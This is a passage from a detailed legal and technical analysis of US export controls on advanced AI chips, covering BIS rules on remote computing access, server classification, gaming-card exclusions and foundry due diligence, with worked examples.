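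It is unclear how much separation would be enough. Cloud companies often copy customers' data between sites in case one fails, and many can move work to a less busy site. An operator might stop doing both for its Chinese customers but continue for everyone else. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers. It also identifies the threshold and the aggregation method as important subjects for public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

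It is also unclear whether unrelated customers count together. BIS's explanation refers once to providing computing power to "an entity" and elsewhere to "companies". If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s, each receives about 4.7 million TPP, for a total of 14.2 million. Counting each company separately would let a very large data center serve only Chinese customers without a license. Counting them together would prevent that, but a small customer could then push the operator over the limit.

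The rule may also be hard to apply when different operators own the sites. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators and connect them with its own software. Each operator would see only a rental below the limit. Training one model this way would be slower because of the long connections, but methods such as Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, published in 2023, reduce the traffic by having groups of accelerators exchange updates only once every few hundred steps. Answering users' questions is easier to split across sites, since each can run its own copy of the model.

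BIS tries to address hidden arrangements by covering indirect access and requiring data centers, foundries and chip exporters to investigate who owns their customers. This is a substantial burden for chip sellers, who may have to investigate the customers of a data center's customers. A precise definition of linked data centers would make these investigations easier, but operators could also use it to work out how to avoid being covered.

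### Exceptions, existing contracts and the five countries

The exemption for commercial recommender systems depends on how the customer uses the chips, so an operator can't tell whether it applies by inspecting the hardware. If a Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s and uses 400 for recommendations, the remaining 600 provide about 9.5 million TPP. The company could later move those 400 to a language model without changing the equipment, raising the total to 15.8 million.

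Data centers that provided more than the limit to these companies before the rule's publication have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to obtain a license. Those that do not may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements could be challenged. This matters to operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions, because they might reasonably have believed that they did not need a license.

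The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The 12,000,000 TPP minimum does not apply to this requirement, which can cover a single accelerator. It covers transfers within those countries as well as shipments to them. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

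According to Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), the exemption for buyers with an American headquarters or parent depends on monthly reports and does not exempt them from the data center control. An American cloud company could therefore send accelerators to its own site in Malaysia under the exemption, but would still need a license if it knew the site would provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies.

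Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates that American computing capacity in 2027 would be 12 times what Chinese companies could use, instead of 6 times, if the United States strictly enforced its rules on remote access and chip smuggling and withdrew H200 licenses. The estimate combines all three measures, so it does not show how much section 744.24 would contribute on its own. It includes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, which shipment figures for China would exclude.

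## Servers, other products containing a controlled chip, and consumer exclusions

Few buyers of AI accelerators receive bare chips. An H100 usually reaches its user on a circuit board inside a server with seven other H100s. Under the EAR, a part built into a machine normally takes the machine's classification, so if BIS controlled only the chip, a company could avoid the license requirement by installing it in a computer.

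A rule that covered every product containing a controlled chip would be too broad. It would apply to hospital scanners and laboratory instruments, whose makers would have to trace the chip through each sale and repair. One commenter told BIS that the October 2022 rules already affected tens of millions of components, programs and other items.

### Computers with a controlled chip inside

Entry 4A090 covers computers, "electronic assemblies" and "components" that contain at least one chip meeting the limits in 3A090. Paragraph 4A090.a covers products with an upper-tier chip, and 4A090.b covers those with a lower-tier one. An electronic assembly is a group of parts that work together and that a technician can replace as a unit, such as a board of accelerators. BIS's *Part 772*, the EAR's glossary, defines a component as an item that is useful only together with a finished product, and treats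 assemblies as components. The two terms overlap, so a drafter could probably drop one.

A commenter complained that a single 3A090 chip was enough to bring a whole civilian computer under the entry, and compared this to the "see-through" rule in the State Department's weapons regulations, under which a controlled part stays controlled inside a larger product. The commenter wanted BIS to exempt such computers unless someone had installed the chip to evade a license.

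BIS refused because companies could then have used assembly to get around the chip control. It also rejected the comparison, saying that the chip changes the computer's technical characteristics and that the computer then has its own classification. For computer exporters, this is mostly a difference of legal form. It matters more for other products, because 4A090 does not cover them just because they contain the chip.

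Entry 4A090 applies only to general-purpose computers. BIS does not classify network security appliances or DNA sequencers, for example, as computers. An exporter has to decide what kind of product it is selling before considering the chip or any encryption. BIS also said that 4A090 would not cover a router or switch, even one that met the performance limits, although an encryption entry might.

This exempts a lot of specialized equipment from the control, but the line is not very precise. A company could sell a box of eight accelerators as a "video analysis appliance" with one program installed. If the buyer can replace that program with a language model, the box is effectively a general-purpose computer. A drafter could make the test clearer by asking whether the buyer can run its own software on the controlled chip.

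### Why BIS added the .z paragraphs

A computer that fits 4A090 can also fit another entry, such as 4A003 if it exceeds the limit for total computing speed, or one in Category 5 if it encrypts data. In 2022 BIS dealt with this by extending the license requirement to any other item on the Commerce Control List that met or exceeded the performance limits in 3A090 or 4A090.

That catch-all was broad but easy to miss. An exporter who looked up an encrypting server under 5A992 would have found a lightly controlled entry, because the extra requirement was in a different part of the regulations. In October 2023 BIS replaced the catch-all with .z paragraphs in seven hardware ECCNs (3A001, 4A003, 4A004, 4A005, 5A002, 5A004 and 5A992) and two software ECCNs (5D002 and 5D992), so exporters now see notice of the extra requirement in the entry that describes their product.

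The disadvantage is that BIS had to predict which entries would overlap. A sonar system in Category 6 that contains an H100 might have fallen under the old wording, but Category 6 has no .z paragraph. The sonar system may need a license for other reasons, and few people would buy one for its accelerator. But if a product worth buying for its accelerator appears under a tenth ECCN, BIS will have to amend the list.

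Once a product is in a .z paragraph, its license requirements largely follow those for the chip. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the requirement based on where a buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered covers 3A090.a and 3A090.b chips, 4A090 computers and the related .z items. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that the buyer's own location does not matter. A Chinese-owned company in Germany therefore can't avoid the requirement by ordering encrypting servers instead of bare accelerators.

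### Parts that contain no controlled chip

Entry 4A090 does not cover an empty server case, a power supply or a board without its accelerators, because none of them contains a 3A090 chip. When BIS wants to control such parts, it usually adds the term "specially designed" to an entry, as it did for some networking equipment in 4A003.g.

The EAR defines "specially designed" in two stages. An item provisionally qualifies if its development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for meeting the limits in an entry, or if it is a part, component, accessory, attachment or software for use in or with a listed product. Accessories are things a product can work without, and BIS gives the grass bag and sun canopy of a riding lawnmower as examples. The second stage releases many of these items, including screws, washers and wire, as well as parts that a company developed for general use.

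Suppose BIS extended 4A090 to specially designed parts, and a company wanted to export a cold plate, a metal block that carries coolant over an H100. The first stage of the "specially designed" test would cover the plate because it is for use in a listed computer. But a part is excluded if it has the same function and performance, and an equivalent shape, as one already in production for a product with only anti-terrorism controls. Nvidia built the H20 around the same kind of die as the H100, and the H20's ECCN had only those controls. If the same plate fits both chips, 4A090 probably wouldn't cover it.

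The exporter might need drawings and development records to prove this, and a customs officer could not tell by inspecting the plate. BIS would gain little, since Chinese factories can make cold plates and server cases. Controlling only products that contain a controlled chip is simpler and covers the part that is hardest to replace.

### Servers made outside the United States

Factories in Taiwan, Mexico and elsewhere assemble many AI servers. Under the *de minimis* rule, such a server is usually subject to the EAR if controlled American-origin content makes up more than 25 percent of its value.

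If a server sells for $300,000 and contains eight American-origin accelerators worth $30,000 each, the accelerators account for $240,000 of the price, or 80 percent. In a $1 million hospital scanner, one of the same accelerators accounts for only 3 percent. The rule therefore separates servers from scanners fairly well without a list of product types.

Only content that would need a license for the destination counts toward the controlled percentage. The same server could have 80 percent controlled content when shipped to China and none when shipped to the United Kingdom. A seller might try to lower the percentage by adding expensive equipment. If the eight accelerators were part of a $1 million system, their share would be 24 percent. BIS's guidance limits this tactic by counting an item as incorporated only if it is essential to the foreign product and customarily sold with it. Putting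 a server in a shipping container with a costly generator would not obviously meet that test.

The bigger weakness is that a chip made in Taiwan may not count as American content at all, even if an American company designed it. The foreign direct product rule for advanced computing addresses this because it depends on how a product was made, not on what share of its value is American. It covers 3A090 chips, 4A090 computers and .z products if they are the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if they come from a factory whose essential equipment is itself a product of such technology. Leading foundries use American chipmaking equipment, so their advanced accelerators generally meet the test, whatever the price.

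A server builder usually can't tell which machines a foundry used. In 2022, BIS published a model certificate that suppliers can use to give customers this information. In 2023, BIS said companies could use the certificate for all of the foreign direct product rules. It also added warning signs to help companies recognize products the rules cover.

The advanced computing version at first applied mainly to products going to China and Macau. BIS extended it to several other groups of countries in 2023 and to the whole world in 2025. The November 2026 rule rescinds most of the framework that made the 2025 change, but Morrison Foerster notes that the worldwide scope remains. A Taiwanese accelerator is therefore subject to the EAR wherever it goes, though not every sale needs a license.

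### Looking through a product when its use is known

New section 744.24, which restricts computing power for Chinese companies, also limits the *de minimis* rule. According to Morrison Foerster, it effectively creates a see-through provision, under which American-origin accelerators remain covered after a company builds them into a foreign-made product. A reexporter cannot rely on the rule's 25 percent threshold if there is knowledge of a prohibited use at any point in the supply chain.

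Suppose the German maker of the $1 million system with 24 percent American content sells it to a data center in Japan. Without the new provision, the system would be below the *de minimis* threshold. Under the provision, the accelerators inside need a license if the maker knows that the data center will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies. The provision does not apply if the system goes to a hospital.

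In 2023 BIS denied that it had created a see-through rule for computers, and it has now created something close to one for a narrower purpose. The use condition makes the provision's breadth much easier to justify, because it lets the provision cover any foreign-made product without requiring a license for every scanner. But it also means companies have to learn how distant customers will use their products. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a company cannot protect itself by not asking.

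It would help if BIS explained whose knowledge matters. A distributor in the Netherlands might not know that its supplier has seen a Chinese customer's rental contract. Under a strict reading of "at any point", the distributor's sale could be unlawful because of a document it never received.

### Classifying an eight-accelerator server

Suppose an American company wants to sell a server to a buyer in China. The server contains eight H100s and two central processors, and it encrypts stored data with a 256-bit key.

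The company first decides what kind of product it has. The server is a general-purpose computer because the buyer can install any software on it. Each H100 has a TPP of 15,824, above the 4,800 threshold, so each is a 3A090.a chip. A computer with even one such chip meets the limits in 4A090.a.

The company then checks 4A003, which uses the adjusted peak performance of the whole computer. An H100 performs about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second. The formula multiplies that speed by 0.9 for a "vector processor" and 0.3 for other processors, so the eight accelerators total either 482 or 161 weighted teraflops. When a commenter asked BIS about this entry, the limit was 29 weighted teraflops and about to rise to 70. The server exceeds both limits under either weighting, so without encryption it would belong in 4A003.z.

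The server's encryption moves it to Category 5, where it is classified under 5A002.z, or under 5A992.z if it qualifies as a mass-market product. The company may need help choosing between them, but both lead to the same regional stability license requirement. It would be a much worse mistake to classify the server under ordinary 5A992 than to confuse these two, because the anti-terrorism controls on ordinary 5A992 do not normally require a license for China.

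Whether the exporter counts TPP for one chip or for several depends on the provision.

| Provision | What the exporter counts | Figure for this server |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090 | TPP of each chip | 15,824 |
| 4A090 and the .z paragraphs | TPP of each chip inside, without adding them | 15,824 |
| 4A003.b | Adjusted peak performance of the whole computer | 161 or 482 weighted teraflops |
| January 2026 review ceilings | TPP and total DRAM bandwidth of each chip | 15,824 TPP and 3,350 gigabytes per second |
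| Section 744.24 | Combined TPP that a data center provides to the Chinese companies | 126,592 for each server |

Under the review policy, the ceilings apply to each chip, not to the server's total TPP. The server's total of 126,592 is far above 21,000, but each H100 is below both ceilings, so the application could qualify for case-by-case review if the seller meets the other conditions. The total counts under section 744.24. A data center could provide Chinese companies with 94 of these servers, or 11,899,648 TPP, but a 95th would exceed the limit.

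Counting each chip separately can produce odd results. A server with eight H20s has a combined TPP of 18,944, higher than a single H100's, but it is outside 4A090 because none of its chips meets 3A090. (Nvidia still needs a license to sell H20s to China because of the government's 2025 letter.) Yet a desktop computer with a single L4, which has a TPP of 1,936, is a 4A090.a computer.

A limit on each server's total would fix that but would be easier to avoid. A manufacturer could sell four accelerators per server instead of eight, or ship a half-empty server and let the buyer add the rest. A computer's classification could also change whenever its owner installed another card. It makes more sense to assess each chip individually when classifying a product, and to add up the chips when the concern is how much computing power a customer receives.

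### Chips not designed or marketed for data centers

BIS excludes many consumer chips from 3A090. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 4,800, and its maker must not have designed or marketed it for data centers. Marketing alone can disqualify a chip, so a gaming chip loses the exclusion if its maker also advertises it for data centers.

An exporter may still be able to use BIS's Notified Advanced Computing exception for a chip that reaches 4,800 TPP. The exporter sends a notice at least 25 days before shipping to China, and the government then decides whether to let the sale proceed or require a license application. The exception covers consumer chips at or above 4,800 TPP and lower-tier data center chips, but not upper-tier data center chips such as the H100.

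Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, is just above the limit. It performs about 330.3 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 330.3 × 16, or 5,285. After the 2023 rule, Nvidia could no longer sell it freely in China. In December 2023 the company introduced the RTX 4090 D, which has 11 percent fewer processing cores. It performs about 294.2 trillion of these operations per second, so its TPP is 4,707, which is 2 percent below the limit.

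Nvidia did much the same with the next generation in January 2025. The RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 6,704, compared with 4,750 for the RTX 5090 D, the version for China. The table compares these cards with the L40, a data center accelerator that uses the same die design as the RTX 4090. The last column shows what would happen if Nvidia marketed each product for data centers.

| Product | TPP | Performance density | Actual classification | If marketed for data centers |
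|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |
| RTX 4090 D | 4,707 | 7.7 | Excluded | 3A090.a |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 8.9 | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |
| RTX 5090 D | 4,750 | 6.3 | Excluded | 3A090.a |
| L40 | 2,896 | 4.8 | 3A090.b | 3A090.b |

The RTX 4090 D has a 63 percent higher TPP than the L40, but only the L40 is a 3A090 chip. This comparison slightly overstates the gaming card's advantage. Nvidia halves the speed of its GeForce cards when they keep running totals in 32 bits, as AI training often does, which makes the RTX 4090 D slower than the L40. TPP does not reflect this restriction because it depends on the bit length of the inputs. The L40 also has twice as much memory. Even so, the two products share a die design, and the law treats them differently largely because of how Nvidia sells them.

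### How well the marketing test works

Nvidia controls how it markets its gaming cards. Since 2017, its license for GeForce drivers, the software that operates the cards, has prohibited most use in data centers, though it does not physically prevent such use. The restriction supports Nvidia's position that the cards are not data center products and encourages large customers to buy more expensive cards.

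Resellers make the design and marketing test harder to apply. Some companies build servers with eight gaming cards and advertise the servers for AI. The exclusion does not make clear whether their advertising counts or only the chipmaker's. If theirs counts, the same RTX 4090 D could be uncontrolled in a gaming computer and controlled under 3A090.a in a rack server. A drafter should specify whose design and marketing count. Choosing the chipmaker would give every exporter the same answer but leave these servers outside the control.

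Buyers can combine gaming cards to make up for each card's limits. Four RTX 4090 Ds have a total TPP of 18,828, more than an H100's. Each card reads about 1,008 gigabytes per second from its 24 gigabytes of memory. Together they can hold the 70-gigabyte model from the earlier examples and generate at most about 58 tokens per second for one user, compared with 57 on an H20 and 48 on an H100. The real figure is lower because the cards must exchange data.

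Pooled gaming cards are a reasonable substitute for running many models, but a poor one for training large ones. The cards have no NVLink and exchange data over a standard connection that carries about 32 gigabytes per second each way, while an H100 can send 450 gigabytes per second to others in its server. Sending the 280 gigabytes of gradient data from the earlier example would take almost nine seconds instead of 0.6. Memory is also an obstacle, because training a 70-billion-weight model at 14 bytes per weight requires about 980 gigabytes before counting other working data, enough to fill 41 gaming cards or 13 H100s.

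### Evidence from recent use

Developers have found ways to run large models on consumer cards. In February 2025 the KTransformers project, which researchers at Tsinghua University helped create, ran a compressed version of DeepSeek's 671-billion-weight R1 model on a computer with one RTX 4090 D. Most of the weights were kept in the computer's ordinary memory, and its central processors did much of the computation. It generated up to about 14 tokens per second, which is fast enough for one person reading the output but would be inefficient for a commercial service with thousands of users.

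Smaller models can run on a single gaming card. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b in August 2025 and said it could run with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many gaming cards have. The same month, the research group Epoch AI found that open models small enough for one top gaming card were matching the performance of the best models from about a year earlier. If that continues, the exclusion will permit sales of hardware that can run increasingly capable models, even if the hardware does not improve.

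Chinese workshops also modify the cards. In 2025, the hardware review outlet Gamers Nexus filmed a workshop moving RTX 4090 chips to new boards with 48 gigabytes of memory, twice the original amount. Other workshops have fitted gaming cards with coolers that let them sit close together in a server. People would have little reason to make these changes for games, so the modifications are good evidence that some buyers want the cards for AI. They do not show how many cards those buyers use or how much computing power the cards add to China's total.

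The government has since restricted some of these cards by memory bandwidth, which matters more than TPP for running models. The RTX 5090 D had a bandwidth of 1,792 gigabytes per second, above the limit of 1,400 reportedly set in the April 2025 letters. In August 2025 Nvidia introduced a second version with the same TPP of 4,750, but with 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32 and a bandwidth of 1,344 gigabytes per second.

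The November 2026 rule has a larger gap. Section 744.24 covers 3A090 chips and products that contain them, so cards that qualify for the exclusion do not appear to count toward its limit. A data center could provide Chinese companies with 10,000 RTX 5090 Ds, or 47.5 million TPP, and remain outside the new requirement. If it used ordinary RTX 5090s, it would exceed the limit at 1,790 cards. The slower connections between gaming cards make the 10,000 RTX 5090 Ds much less useful for training than their total TPP suggests, but they could still handle a lot of inference.

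The older supercomputer control may cover some large groups of gaming cards. An RTX 4090 D performs about 73.5 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so 2,722 of them exceed the 200-petaflop threshold. A supplier that knows its cards will go into such a cluster in China could need a license if the cluster fits within the volume limit. The control does not cover smaller groups, or sales by a shop that does not know where its cards will end up.

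### What would happen without the exclusion

BIS could remove the exclusion and apply every 3A090 test to consumer chips, but this would affect far more than the most expensive gaming cards. The RTX 5070, which Nvidia launched in 2025 at $549, has a TPP of about 1,976 and a die of roughly 263 square millimeters, which gives it a performance density of about 7.5. Without the exclusion, it would be in the same tier as the H100.

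Sony's PlayStation 5 Pro could be affected too. Sony rates its main chip at 300 trillion 8-bit operations per second. If that figure does not assume sparsity, the chip has a TPP of 2,400 and, on a die of less than 300 square millimeters, a performance density above 8. Workstations for film editing and engineering use similar graphics chips. BIS would have to process applications for consumer sales or write new exceptions that restore much of the present exclusion.

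Lowering the 4,800 limit for consumer chips is more practical, and the RTX 5090 D suggests it might harm gamers less than expected. Nvidia cut the card's AI arithmetic performance by 29 percent but kept as many general graphics cores as the RTX 5090 has. Manufacturers can therefore restrict the two kinds of performance separately, at least to some extent. But games increasingly use AI arithmetic to sharpen images and generate extra frames, so a very low limit would still make the cards worse for gaming.

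A limit on memory bandwidth or capacity would better target running models. BIS could also keep the chip's classification unchanged and require a license when a seller knows that a large number of gaming cards will go to a data center. That would avoid restricting a single card for a student's computer. It would work best against large, direct orders and do little to stop a buyer who collects cards from dozens of shops.

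### Ordinary central processors

Server processors raise a similar problem because some now have circuits for AI arithmetic. Intel's Xeon 6980P has 128 cores, each of which can perform 1,024 dense 16-bit operations per clock cycle. At its base speed of 2 billion cycles per second, it would perform 262 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of about 4,194. At 2.3 billion cycles per second, its TPP would exceed 4,800. Whether it passes that level depends on the speed its matrix circuits can reach, which is not necessarily the highest speed on the data sheet.

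A note in 3A090 lists graphics processors, neural processors and several other types of chip as examples. It neither lists nor excludes central processors, so a literal reading could cover one such as Intel's Xeon, which most customers buy for databases and websites. The Xeon's marketing does not exclude it, because Intel sells it for data centers.

Some draft laws avoid this uncertainty by excluding ordinary central processors, while S. 321 includes them by name. An exclusion is sensible if the purpose is to restrict AI accelerators, but it needs to be more specific than "central processing unit". AMD's MI300A has a TPP of about 15,690, but AMD could describe it as a kind of central processor because it combines 24 central processor cores with a large graphics processor in one package. To keep such chips from being excluded, a drafter could limit the exclusion to packages in which the central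 processor cores do most of the arithmetic, or apply the thresholds separately to any other processing units in the package.

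## Classifying a chip whose performance the manufacturer cannot see

A distributor can look up the speed of an Nvidia accelerator, but a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, may have no independent source for the speed of a new chip. The customer supplies the layout file, which describes the shapes to print on each layer of silicon, and any data sheet. BIS acknowledged in January 2025 that a chip's performance can be hard to work out from its layout, and that a contract may forbid the foundry to try.

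The foundry may not know what the finished product will be. Many customers send the silicon to a separate packaging and testing company, known in the rules as an OSAT. If that company puts two 3,000 TPP dies in one package, the finished chip has a TPP of 6,000.

In 2023 BIS tried to help foundries with a warning sign, "Red Flag 19", which required them to investigate if a product would contain both more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. But some controlled chips meet neither condition. Nvidia's L4, a 3A090.a chip, has about 36 billion transistors and no HBM. A dishonest customer could keep a controlled design under 50 billion transistors, supply a false data sheet and avoid triggering the red flag.

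### The Sophgo order

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found a die made by the foundry TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of US restrictions. Reuters reported that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and informed the US government. Sophgo denied having any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei.

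The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million of these dies. At about 5,000 TPP each, 2 million dies would have the combined TPP of roughly 630,000 H100s. Huawei could not have used all of the dies, because some fail in packaging and each accelerator also needs HBM.

In January 2025 BIS added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to its Entity List of restricted buyers. Fourteen were in China and two in Singapore. Reuters reported that April that a Commerce Department investigation of TSMC could end in a penalty of $1 billion or more, though this is not a finding that TSMC broke the law. BIS can generally impose civil penalties on a company that did not know it was breaking the rules, so a foundry risks a penalty even if a customer deceived it.

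### A presumption based on the manufacturing process

BIS published its foundry due diligence rule the same month. Foundries now start from how they made the chip, which they always know, instead of from the customer's description of it.

The rule covers "applicable advanced logic integrated circuits", meaning logic chips made at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, or with non-planar transistors. BIS uses a 2016 industry roadmap's definition of the node, so a foundry can't avoid the rule by renaming its process. The definition applies whether or not a chip is meant for AI, so it covers phone processors, car chips and network switches as well as accelerators.

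When a foundry or packaging company exports, reexports or transfers one of these chips, it must presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and that its maker designed or marketed it for data centers. The presumption about data centers removes the exclusion for consumer chips. The company must follow every license requirement for 3A090.a chips unless it overcomes the presumption.

The presumption applies only to foundries and packaging companies. A distributor that resells the same chip classifies it by its actual performance. The presumption also doesn't cover finished computers in 4A090, so it mostly affects a chip's early shipments, from the foundry to the packaging company or the designer.

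### Overcoming the presumption

One way for a foundry to show that a chip is not in 3A090.a is to rely on a data sheet, or another statement of TPP and performance density, if the government trusts the chip's designer. BIS initially listed 33 "approved" designers, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek. Others can apply to a committee of government agencies, unless they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in Macau or a Group D:5 country.

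"Authorized" designers get the same treatment without prior vetting. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two country groups made up largely of US allies and partners, and neither they nor a parent company can be located in Macau or a D:5 country. They must also tell the foundry the chips' names and quantities, among other details, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter. The foundry fills in a form with 21 questions about the designer, such as whether it lacks a website, shares an address with a military facility or is paying more than the market price.

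This status is meant to be temporary. BIS moved the cutoff from April 13 to December 31, 2026. After that, a designer remains authorized only if it has applied for approved status, and for only 180 days. BIS's summary suggests that the 180 days start at the cutoff, but under the note in 3A090 they run from the date of the application. Read literally, the note gives no extra time to a company that applied in June 2026, while one that applies on December 31 has until late June 2027.

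The other two routes depend on who packages the chip. Either the foundry packages it outside Macau and the D:5 countries, or an approved packaging company does. BIS initially listed 24 approved companies. In both cases, the packager must attest that the finished chip's transistor count is below a set limit. From 2027, that limit is higher for chips without HBM.

| Date of export | Limit for a chip with HBM | Limit for a chip without HBM |
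|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | 30 billion (no higher figure given) |
| 2029 and later | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The 2028 row is probably a mistake. BIS set the higher limits for exports "completed in 2027" and for those in "2029 or thereafter", but no provision covers 2028. Under the literal text, a foundry could use this route for a chip with 33 billion transistors in 2027 and from 2029 onward, but not in 2028.

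The January 2025 text has a worse error. BIS's explanation says the presumption remains for chips above the limits, but paragraph d of the note requires foundries to presume that chips *below* them are in 3A090.a. As written, paragraph d contradicts the two packaging routes, which would then have no purpose. A foundry can work out what BIS meant, but it shouldn't have to, because BIS wrote the rule to give foundries clear criteria.

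### Why BIS counts transistors

A chip needs more transistors to do more multiplications at once, so a small transistor count limits how fast it can be. The count is also much easier to check than TPP, because the foundry knows its process and the size of the die, and the packaging company knows how many dies went into the package. As with TPP, the count for a package is the total for all its advanced logic dies.

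The simpler of the rule's two ways to count transistors is to multiply the die's area by the number the process can fit in a square millimeter. TSMC's 7-nanometer process can fit about 91 million, so a die reaches 30 billion at about 330 square millimeters. The Ascend 910B's main die is roughly twice that size. Sophgo, as a Chinese company, could not have been an approved or authorized designer, so the 2025 rule would probably have stopped its order if TSMC had applied it.

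This method overstates the count for most chips, because designers rarely fill a die at maximum density. The A100, made with the same generation of process, averages only about 66 million transistors per square millimeter. In close cases, the foundry can therefore use standard design software to estimate the transistor count from the layout file, which is much easier than estimating the chip's speed.

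Transistor count is still a rough substitute for performance. Apple's M2 Pro, a laptop processor, has 40 billion transistors but is far too slow at AI arithmetic for 3A090. It avoids being treated as a 3A090 chip only because Apple is an approved designer. It is more worrying that some advanced AI chips fall below the limits. BIS considered a chip below them "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip, but Groq's first chip has about 27 billion transistors and a TPP of about 6,000, which puts it in 3A090.a. Google's TPU v4, which has 22 billion transistors, HBM and a TPP of 4,400, is also in 3A090.a because of its performance density.

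Both of those chips do little except AI arithmetic, so they need fewer transistors for a given TPP than a graphics processor does. A designer trying to evade the rule could build the same kind of chip. At 16 nanometers, a single die would need to be about 1,000 square millimeters, larger than standard equipment can print, to reach 30 billion transistors by the area method. The transistor limit therefore hardly restricts chips made on the oldest processes in the definition. A limit that varied with the process, or one on the number of multipliers in the layout, would be harder to get around, though a multiplier limit would require the foundry to examine its customer's design.

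### The November 2026 changes

In November 2026 BIS reduced the number of ways some designers can overcome the presumption. Morrison Foerster notes that the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorized and that are located, or have their ultimate parent's headquarters, in places where advanced chips need a license.

이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article in a South Korean trade newspaper, reports that neither packaging route is now available if the designer or its parent is in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, which include China and Russia, or in one of the five countries the same rule added to the license requirement, such as Malaysia. Only the route for approved and authorized designers remains. According to 이, the packaging routes had mainly served smaller designers without approved status, and the change is meant to stop Chinese investors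 from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips divided to stay under the transistor limit.

A buyer can get around the transistor count by putting four small chips on a board, each in its own package and below 30 billion transistors, because no packaging company would have to report the total. BIS could have made this less attractive by lowering the limit, but that would have affected honest designers everywhere. Closing the routes by location burdens a smaller group.

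It also catches many chips that nobody would use for AI training. Xiaomi's XRING O1, a phone processor that TSMC makes at 3 nanometers, has 19 billion transistors and could have passed the transistor-count test. Xiaomi is headquartered in Beijing, so it can't become an approved designer. If the exclusion works as described, TSMC must now treat the chip as a data center accelerator and would need a license to ship it to China. The case-by-case review that BIS introduced in January 2026 covers only exports from the United States, so an application to ship from Taiwan would face a presumption of denial.

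Israel is a less certain case. It is in Group D:4, but BIS has exempted it from the regional license requirement for these chips. BIS's summary refers to destinations that face a license requirement, which would exclude Israel, but the list of country groups would include it. Israeli designers without approved or authorized status need to check the wording of the amended note.

### A camera chip from Malaysia

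Suppose a Malaysian company with no foreign parent designs a processor for security cameras. A Taiwanese foundry makes it at 7 nanometers on a 200-square-millimeter die, and ASE, an approved packaging company in Taiwan, packages it without HBM and ships it to Malaysia. The chip performs 40 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 320, a fifth of the lowest TPP threshold in 3A090.

| Step | Before November 19, 2026 | After |
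|---|---|---|
| Does the presumption apply? | Yes, because of the 7-nanometer process | Yes |
| Can the designer's data sheet overcome it? | No, because the designer is neither approved nor authorized | No |
| Can ASE's count overcome it? | Yes: 200 × 91 million = 18.2 billion | No, because of the designer's location |
| Result | ASE classifies the chip by its actual performance and needs no advanced chip license | ASE needs a license to ship the chip to Malaysia |

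The chip has not changed, but the designer cannot use authorized status because Malaysia is not in either eligible country group. A license exception for chip development and production doesn't help either, because its 2025 version covered 3A090.a chips only if an approved or authorized designer had made them.

The company can apply to become an approved designer. It would have to describe its ownership and any links to governments or militaries, list the advanced chips it expects to design, keep records and accept visits from US officials. It should be eligible, because the regulation requires only that an applicant has designed chips or has credible plans to. There is some doubt because BIS's 2025 explanation describes applicants as companies that plan to produce 3A090.a chips, and this company has no such plans. BIS could clarify this in one sentence, and it has more reason to now that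 ordinary designers need to be on the list.

If the company were headquartered in the Netherlands, it could still use authorized status until the end of the year and send the foundry its data sheet. If it had a Chinese parent, it could not become approved.

### Testing the finished chip

A laboratory can measure a chip's performance directly, so it doesn't have to be inferred from how a foundry made the chip. BIS requires such testing for sales to China under the January 2026 review policy. Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm the specifications in the license application, including TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the amount of memory in the package. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test there and have no financial interest in any party to the sale. It can test a sample but must choose the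 sample itself.

The choice of sample matters because an exporter who picked the chips could submit only those that comply. If 5 percent of a large shipment were faster than declared, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them about 8 percent of the time, and a random sample of 100 less than 1 percent of the time.

Testing can understate a chip's performance, because a test program normally falls short of the peak speed that TPP measures. A high result proves that a chip is fast, but a low one might mean that the laboratory used poor software or that the maker had temporarily disabled part of the chip. To rule out these explanations, the laboratory needs to know how many multipliers the chip contains and how fast they can run. The H200's design is well known, but this information is hard to get for a chip from an unfamiliar company, which is where a test would be most useful.

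Testing every shipment would also come too late for a foundry, which has to decide whether to make the chips at all. It would be better to test the first prototypes, before volume production begins. The foundry could select them, have a trusted company package them, and confirm later that the production layout had not changed. The Malaysian company could then prove its chip is slow without waiting for approved status. Prototype testing would not have been enough in the Sophgo case unless the government also controlled the final packaging, because a customer can add HBM or a second die after the test.

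### Costs for lawful designers

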